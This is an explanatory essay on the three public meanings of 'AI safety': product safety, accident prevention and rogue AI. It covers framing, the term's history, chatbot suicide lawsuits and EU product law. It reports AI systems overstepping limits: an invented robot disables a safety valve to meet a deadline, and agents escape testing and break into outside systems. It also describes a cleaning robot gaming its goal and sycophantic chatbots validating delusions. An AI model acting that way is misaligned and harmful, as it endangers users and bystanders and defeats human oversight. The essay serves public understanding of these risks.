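# What "AI safety" means in public: product safety, accident prevention and rogue AI

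## How one phrase came to have three meanings

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers have used the phrase since the early 2010s, and since 2023 governments, companies and newspapers have used it too, often without agreeing on which harms they mean. Most public uses have one of three meanings. In the product meaning, AI safety is a seller's duty to release AI products that do not injure users or others. In the accident meaning, it is preventing unintended harm from systems that fail, or that people design, operate or oversee badly. In the rogue-AI meaning, it is keeping capable AI systems from acting against the people who built or use them.

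An invented case shows how much these meanings differ. Parents tell a household robot to have a bath ready for their four-year-old by seven o'clock. The robot fills the tub with water at 60 degrees, and the water scalds the child. Investigators later find that limescale had made the robot's temperature sensor read low, and that a software update from the maker had removed a second check on the water. The parents had silenced the robot's spoken warnings, which went off several times a day. According to its log, the robot had also switched off the valve that caps the hot tap's temperature, because the valve slowed the flow and would have made the bath late.

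Three people could describe this incident differently without any of them lying or being confused. The family's lawyer would say that the maker sold a defective product. An accident investigator would describe a chain of faults (sensor, update, silenced alarm, disabled valve), each probably harmless alone. Someone who read only the log might say that the robot acted against the family, since it removed a safeguard that was blocking its task.

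### Frames

Each of the three meanings is what communication scholars call a frame. Robert Entman explained in *Framing* (1993) that people frame an issue when they pick out certain parts of it and make those parts more prominent, and so promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. In his example, American journalists covering foreign news during the cold war presented certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

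Entman's four functions turn into four questions that anyone can put to a statement about AI safety.

| | Product meaning | Accident meaning | Rogue-AI meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is the problem?** | A product injures its users or bystanders | A system does harm that nobody intended | A capable system works against the people who built or use it |
| **What caused it?** | A defect in manufacture, design or warning | Several faults together, in equipment, design, operation and oversight | Aims or strategies that developers and users did not intend |
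| **Who is to blame?** | The seller | Many people a little: designers, operators, managers, regulators | Developers who built something they could not control; in fiction, often the machine |
| **What is the remedy?** | Testing before sale, warnings, recalls, compensation | Backup safeguards, incident reports, investigations, better oversight | Research on controlling AI, limits on what systems may do, for some people a halt to development |
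| **The scalded child** | The maker sold a robot with a poor sensor and a missing check | Four small failures lined up on one evening | The robot switched off a safety valve to meet a deadline |

Frames also leave things out, and Entman thought the omissions could matter as much as the contents. The lawyer cares about the silenced warnings only because the maker will bring them up in defence. The reader of the log skips the limescale. Entman also pointed out that a listener may not share the speaker's frame, so a researcher can say "AI safety" to mean preventing human extinction while a listener thinks of seat belts.

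He also observed, following the sociologist William Gamson, that a frame gains great power once it is built into an accepted term such as "affirmative action", because anyone who uses a different term risks sounding ignorant. "AI safety" is unusual because it is an accepted term with at least three frames, so people argue about what it covers rather than which term to use.

Framing only partly explains the different meanings of AI safety. Entman illustrated framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about an imaginary disease that threatens 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects chose it. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 percent did. Those two descriptions are arithmetically identical, but the three descriptions of the robot are not equivalent. Whether the robot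 switched off the valve, and why, is a question of fact, and the answer could rule out one description or be consistent with all three. Choosing among the meanings of AI safety is therefore partly a choice of emphasis and partly an uncertain judgement about what AI systems do.

### Four terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and only partly from rules that programmers wrote. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human approval. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or strategies that its developers or users did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

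A machine can be misaligned without malice or a breakdown. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) takes an example from a standard textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again, even though every part works. One can call this an accident, since the designers wrote down the wrong goal, or a very small case of a machine working against its owner. People who favour the accident meaning and people who favour the rogue-AI meaning can agree about the vacuum cleaner, but they disagree about whether failures of this kind stay small and correctable as systems become more capable.

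### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

The people who first organised around the fear of uncontrollable machines did not call their subject AI safety. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of formal work to the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build advanced AI safely, and wrote about "Friendly AI", meaning a generally benevolent system whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. The institute later turned from building such systems to studying their dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on the same dangers and brought them to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines far smarter than the best human minds. "Friendly" was a technical term in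 this circle, but to everyone else it sounded like a description of temperament, which placed the whole problem in the machine's character.

At a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, introduced the term "AI safety engineering". He listed past failures of AI systems and argued that such failures would become more frequent and more serious as the systems became more capable. He thus treated ordinary malfunctions and future catastrophes as parts of the same trend, and the phrase "AI safety" has encouraged roughly the same view since.

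In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that aimed to reduce existential risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter contains neither "AI safety" nor "extinction". Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided press coverage of the alleged risks had damaged the field. Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated the letter, was looking for common ground between the two camps.

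People writing and talking about the letter, though, were already using the phrase. In a notice dated 11 January 2015, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced signatures from "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" and named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, as examples of the safety researchers. Four days later Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants and, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said he had signed the letter because "AI safety is important". The next year, machine-learning researchers used the phrase in the title of a widely read paper about accidents, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

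### Krueger's account

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who describes himself as a long-time member of the community worried about extinction, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that this community took up the term "AI safety" around 2015. He says the aim was to make its concern legitimate by widening it to include things like self-driving cars that do not crash. He thinks this partly worked, but the community lost its distinct name. Some of its members then popularised "AI existential safety" to restore the distinction. When Krueger joined Britain's AI Safety Institute as a founding research director, his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not the version that included "existential".

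This account comes from one participant, who helped promote the replacement term and was writing from memory years later. Parts of it can be compared with what people wrote at the time.

The research document that accompanied the 2015 letter confirms the widening. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark began with "short-term" priorities, which covered unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and software reliability and security. They then turned to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They compared work on these to home insurance, arguing that it was justified as long as the probability of building such machines was too high to neglect. Krueger remembers the same division into short-term and long-term safety, with questions of ethics grouped with car crashes on the short-term side.

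Respectability also had advantages. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, noted that existential risk from AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, which deterred some academics from discussing it. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute as *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch guessed that at least 30 percent of the computer scientists he talked to accepted that the risk might be real, up from roughly zero six years earlier. That figure is his impression, and it covers only people willing to discuss the subject with him. The stigma persisted. In March 2023 the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Krueger (2023) opened *Facing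 AI extinction*, an appeal to his colleagues to speak up, with this episode.

The motive is harder to establish. Neither the letter nor the Cambridge notice contains any hint of a plan to gain legitimacy by association with self-driving cars, and there are more innocent explanations. Tegmark wanted a text that sceptics could sign. Critch and Krueger observed that most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain it through those problems to be concrete. Critch comes close to supporting Krueger on the motive, because he called "AI safety" a "euphemism" for preventing extinction. But the two men wrote a hundred-page report together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

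Krueger's dating also needs adjusting. The Cambridge notice treats "AI safety researchers" as a familiar category, and the three people it lists were known for their work on superintelligence. So in early 2015 the phrase already had a narrow meaning among insiders, and it began to circulate more widely around then.

That helps explain a small discrepancy between the two accounts. Krueger describes people broadening their own concern, while Critch describes insiders who kept using a broad term narrowly. He repeatedly heard colleagues say that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". Both probably happened. Newcomers took the term at face value and brought in their work on cars and household robots, while many of those already in the field kept using it to mean preventing extinction.

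The last part of Krueger's account, on "existential safety", is well supported. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger devoted a section to the distinction between AI safety and existential safety. They held that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, and that solutions to present-day problems such as car crashes might help later if they carried over to more powerful systems, but could create a false sense of security if they did not. *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) reproduces the definitions Critch settled on. AI safety is getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, and AI existential safety is the extreme special case of preventing risks to humanity at least as grave, morally, as extinction. Burden and colleagues adopted the second definition word for word in their history. Even so, Krueger says "AI safety" is once again common shorthand for preventing extinction,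 while it also covers a good deal else.

### 2023

Until then this had been a quarrel among a fairly small group of researchers. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, searched the news database Nexis for the phrase and found that English-language coverage rose sharply soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States both announced AI Safety Institutes. Britain dropped that name in 2025.

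Brigitte Nerlich, who writes about science and the public and claims no expertise in AI, then wrote a blog post about trying to find out what the phrase meant, and came across all three meanings. An encyclopaedia entry defined it in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. Nerlich considered a comparison with seat belts but decided it did not fit, because AI is used in trains, hospitals and banks alike. The experts getting public attention linked AI safety to existential risk.

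Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported that by March 2024, people in the industry were pushing for the term to cover many more harms than physical threats. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, told Semafor that he would rather people named the specific thing that worried them, such as deepfakes.

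## AI safety as product safety

In the product sense, AI safety is the seller's duty to prevent injuries from what it has put on the market, whether or not the system has aims of its own. People usually discover a breach when somebody gets hurt. Tech Justice Law (2026), an American group that sues chatbot makers, uses the term this way. It lists "AI Safety" among the issues it works on, and in October 2026 it accused OpenAI of choosing to release "a dangerous and defective product".

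Courts and regulators have applied this idea to cars, drugs and kitchen appliances for about a century without having to determine a machine's intentions. The product meaning also keeps attention on the company. Meghan Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, argues that discussing what AI might decide to do by itself draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. California's legislature had a similar worry, and since January 2026 a state law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

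### Defects

Someone who sues a seller over an injury has to show that the product was defective, meaning that a flaw in its manufacture, design or warnings made it unreasonably dangerous. A cut from a kitchen knife is not enough by itself. American law varies by state, but many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a loose bolt in one car out of thousands. The seller is strictly liable for it, so the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. A design defect is present in every copy because the design itself was bad. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must point to a reasonable alternative design, a feasible change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk and without which the product is not reasonably safe. A warning defect exists when better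 instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk.

The household robot that scalded a child could have all of these defects. If a factory worker had fitted the temperature sensor badly, that would be a manufacturing defect. The missing second check on the water is a matter of design, and the family's lawyer could easily find an alternative, since the robot had the check until the maker's update removed it. Warnings that go off several times a day until the owners silence them may be no better than none. The lawyer would also ask why the maker built a robot that could switch off the safety valve, and would not need to know why the robot did so.

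Most of the chatbot cases are in California, where the law favors plaintiffs more than the Restatement does. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), plaintiffs have been able to win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

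AI models fit the legal categories of product defect imperfectly. Every copy of a model is the same, so one faulty copy among thousands is unlikely. But because a model's behaviour comes mostly from training, it can do things that no designer chose. A lawyer could call this a departure from the intended design, which would bring the strictest liability, or a poor choice of training method, which would be a design defect. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have focused on design and warnings.

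### What a safeguard is worth

Whether an alternative design is reasonable depends largely on costs and benefits. Judge Learned Hand put this kind of reasoning into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A person is careless, on Hand's account, for omitting a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Hand was describing negligence, which is ordinary carelessness, but courts that weigh the risks and benefits of a design reason in much the same way. Since few precautions work perfectly, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

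Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and its maker could add a safeguard that stops a conversation about suicide and connects the user to a crisis line. The safeguard would cost $4 million a year, or 40 cents per user, including a dollar value for the burden on people it interrupts needlessly, such as novelists. Suppose also that it prevents two deaths a year and that each death counts as a loss of $10 million. It then lowers each user's risk by 2 in 10 million, so P × L is $2 per user. That is more than 40 cents, so leaving the safeguard out is careless. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

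| Precaution | B, per user | Deaths prevented per year | P × L, per user | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop, on the plaintiffs' estimate | $0.40 | 2 | $2.00 | Yes |
| Automatic stop, on the company's estimate | $0.40 | 0.2 | $0.20 | No |
| Human reviewers as well | $6.00 more | 0.5 more | $0.50 | No |

Many people find it repellent that the formula does not require every precaution that would save a life. The formula also depends on P, and nobody knows its value. The two sides in the table agree on the cost of the safeguard and the value of a life but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how often the chatbot contributes to a death.

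### Garcia and the question of what a product is

Strict liability applies to products. Someone who provides a service, such as a doctor or an accountant, is normally liable only for carelessness. According to slides published by George Mason University (2026), whether a chatbot counts as a product determines whether it falls under a well-developed set of liability rules that some people consider "highly punitive". The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product.

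The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself at 14 after months of conversation with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, along with its founders and Google. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that free-speech law protected its output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead.

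Conway had little guidance. Florida's highest court had adopted an older Restatement rule that lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term. Judges had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and had rejected claims over Dungeons & Dragons books and a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had accepted that the Lyft app was a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. His claim was about how the app worked, not about any idea it expressed.

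Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design, including complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no proper way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent material, and that the company had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

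This line is hard to draw for a chatbot. Conway treated the human mannerisms as design, but a user meets them only as words, for instance when a character stutters to seem nervous. How a company trains a model is also a design choice, and its result is nearly always text. A later judge could accept Conway's principle and still classify many features differently.

The ruling is also preliminary. At that stage a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. On free speech, she wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects to this and calls the ruling a miss. If appeals courts agree with that objection, plaintiffs could still sue over missing age checks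 but would have much more trouble suing over anything a chatbot said.

In January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling, the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. They admitted no liability in the filings, according to Fortune (2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

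Lawyers have nonetheless taken the decision seriously. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes it as extending to AI an approach that courts had developed in social media addiction cases, where judges look at what a feature does and how the company designed it. Plaintiffs may not always need to show that something is a product, though, because a finding of negligence does not depend on it. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which reports the verdict, argues that California should go further and apply product liability to such features.

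### The ChatGPT cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability after his suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, they have a nearly ideal argument that a safer design was available, because OpenAI could hardly call the safeguard unfeasible. It is less clear that the safeguard would work as well on self-harm, because a long conversation can become dangerous gradually, while a request for song lyrics is easy to recognise.

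OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued mainly that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle the matter, since a product can be defective because it is dangerous to vulnerable people whom the seller should expect among its customers. The referrals can also support either side, because they show that a safeguard operated and that the conversation continued afterwards.

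More suits followed. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), highlighted the case of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, whose family blames his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge joined a group of these cases, including Raine's, into one coordinated proceeding officially titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves.

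By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. It was still under way on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described one of the newer plaintiffs, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

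On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies deception as the main charge in the complaints. The states say that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. As evidence, they cite the company's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The vagueness of "AI safety" therefore has legal consequences. A company may use "safety research" to mean the study of how to control future systems, but a state can sue if parents take the phrase as a promise about the chatbot on a child's phone.

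### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring claims over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

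The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and someone would then have to reintroduce it. Durbin will not be there to do so because he is not running for re-election. Even if a future version passes, it would only remove the argument that a chatbot is a service. Companies could still argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech under the First Amendment, which Congress cannot override by statute.

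### Europe's product law

The European Union has gone further than the United States in treating AI as a product, through two laws. The AI Act of 2024 regulates systems before and after they reach the market, and the new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm.

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. It sorts AI by risk and bans a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Chatbot providers generally have a lighter duty to let people know that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no new duties for most other software.

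Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For many uses the maker carries out the assessment itself, but for products such as medical devices an independent body often has to take part. The maker then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. After that, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections and take the system off the market.

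Legislators worry that AI, unlike a kettle, could threaten fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the EU's AI Act covers both. An engineer can measure how hot a kettle's handle gets, but there is no comparable test for whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly. The Act therefore relies heavily on technical standards, which European standards bodies have been slow to finish.

Partly for that reason, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the rules were due to apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

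The Product Liability Directive is on schedule and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and states that software, including AI, is a product however the seller supplies it, so the argument before Judge Conway over that question will not arise under it. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control.

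Other changes would matter in a case like Raine's. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In the example of the invented chatbot safeguard, the directive shifts some of the burden of uncertainty about P onto the seller.

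### Laptops and aircraft

All of this law assumes that an AI system can be safe or unsafe. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2025) argues that AI as a technology cannot be either. He asks readers to imagine a campaign for "laptop safety". People do harmful things with laptops, but it would be odd to call the laptop unsafe for that reason. He argues that AI is also a general-purpose technology, and that whether it does harm depends on how someone applies it. He prefers the term "responsible AI", which puts the duty on those who build and use the applications.

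Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more detailed argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Suppose someone asks a model to write a persuasive email. The email might be for marketing or for phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into opening a malicious link. The text can be the same in both cases, because the malice is in the link and the sender's plans, and the model has access to neither. Training the model to refuse will annoy honest marketers and barely slow down criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. They think defences belong mostly downstream, for instance in email filters that check links.

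This argument is convincing about phishing because the harm depends on facts outside the conversation, as it does in much of the deliberate misuse that people worry about. Ng says that not all danger is like this. He writes that an aircraft can be unsafe even with an attentive and skilled pilot because of how engineers built it. He wants safe cars, blenders and dialysis machines for the same reason.

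One way to test whether AI models are more like laptops or aircraft is to keep the users the same and change the model. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The model's behavior changed because OpenAI had changed its training, while the users were the same. The attorneys general also complain of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which they regard as a means of keeping users engaged and dependent. If they are right about its effects, this danger comes from how the model is built.

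Product law also addresses the point that safety depends on use. Courts judge a design against the uses and misuses that the maker could foresee, so they do not have to decide whether a product is safe in the abstract. A teenager in distress is a foreseeable user of a chatbot. The EU's AI Act regulates both the uses of AI and the models themselves. Its risk classes depend mainly on what a system is for, much as Ng would like. But the Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, regardless of how the model is used.

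Ng's comparison is weakest for AI agents. A laptop does little between its user's instructions, while an agent may choose hundreds of steps by itself. The user is responsible for less of the outcome when the agent makes more of the decisions.

### Hard cases

An AI system can cause harm before the company sells anything. In July 2026, for example, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company's platform. Strict liability traditionally applies to sellers of a product, and in this case there was no sale. Europe's laws have a similar gap. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. Under the new directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

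People who want to sue over such events have therefore turned to other respectable legal theories, which do not treat the agent as a product. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's attorney general added to the state's suit a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined in November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under that California statute, and these plaintiffs are seeking a court order. A victim could also sue for negligence, or argue that testing such agents is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which the law imposes strict liability even if nothing was sold.

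Harm to people who are not customers looks easier to treat as a matter of product safety. Courts long ago extended strict liability to bystanders whom a maker could foresee, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, and Conway cited a 1976 Florida decision that did so. The chatbot cases are more complicated because a person, not the product, usually inflicts the harm. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother", according to Fortune (2025). His estate has sued separately over his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case while a state court dealt with the heirs' case. The Daily Journal (2026) explained that the estate's case centres on the danger to the user and the heirs' case on the danger to somebody else.

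OpenAI's defense in a Florida case shows an obstacle for plaintiffs like Adams's heirs. A woman there alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is harder to make in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The families there say that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. But failing to call the police would be the company's wrongdoing even if the chatbot had worked perfectly. The families also claim that the product was defective, and that claim could easily have a different outcome.

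When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no human wrongdoer between the product and the victim. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These cases are more like the car with bad brakes than a shooting. But product liability mainly compensates for bodily injury and property damage, and an intrusion may cause neither. Europe's new directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only for individuals who do not use the data professionally, so a university or a government agency could not claim under it.

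Some harms would be too large for any court to compensate, and human extinction would leave no plaintiff and no court. Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the harm they cause, but no company can pay more than it has. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would benefit from the company spending $2 billion to remove the risk. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it does better financially by skipping the precaution.

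Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the company took. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happened, while they could still afford to. The scheme depends on small accidents happening first, and on juries estimating the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them severely when the actual harm is small.

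Regulators can instead act before a sale, as they do when they approve drugs and certify aircraft. This is the best protection that product safety offers against catastrophe, and some recent statutes on catastrophic AI risk partly take this approach. But approval requires a test that reveals the danger without causing it, and a test can itself cause harm, as when agents escaped from one and broke into Hugging Face.

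## AI safety as accident prevention

AI safety as accident prevention continues a much older effort to keep aircraft, reactors and hospitals from hurting people by mistake. It applies whether or not the system has been sold, so damage an AI agent does during a company's own tests counts as much as damage from a chatbot on a child's phone. Accident investigators try to prevent further accidents, while courts mainly decide who should pay. Some investigators protect witnesses from punishment in order to learn what happened.

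In safety science, the study and practice of preventing accidents, safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, as *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains. A safe car can still kill someone under this definition, because people accept some risk in exchange for getting around. The risk they accept depends on the setting, so a robot that runs baths might be safe in a home with only adults but unsafe in one with a toddler. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) also distinguishes harm by intent, calling unintended harm an accident or incident and malicious harm a security event.

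No calculation can settle how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, thought that experts should measure risks and that a democratic society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide which ones are acceptable.

### Likelihood times severity

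Safety engineers usually measure a risk much as Judge Hand did, by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. In an example with invented numbers, a million households own a robot like the one that scalded the child. The robots cause 10,000 minor injuries a year, at a cost of $1,000 each. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a bad software update makes thousands of robots leave the gas on overnight, killing 10,000 people. At $10 million per death, as in the chatbot example, this would cost $100 billion.

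| | How often | Loss each time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor injuries** | 10,000 a year | $1,000 | $10 million |
| **Gas disaster** | 1 year in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |

The two risks come out equal, but few people would treat them that way. One reason is that the risk to an individual differs from the risk to a society, a distinction Starr drew. If two million people live with these robots, each of them has a 1 in 2 million chance per year of dying in the gas disaster. Starr suggested an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 for nuclear power, so each person is very safe by that standard. A society might still refuse a technology that could kill 10,000 people in one night.

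A second problem is that nobody can observe the smaller probability. The company can count minor injuries within weeks, but a decade without a gas disaster is 99.9 percent likely if the true chance is 1 in 10,000 per year, and 99 percent likely if it is 1 in 1,000. Such a decade therefore provides almost no evidence about which figure is right, although the expected loss is ten times larger at 1 in 1,000.

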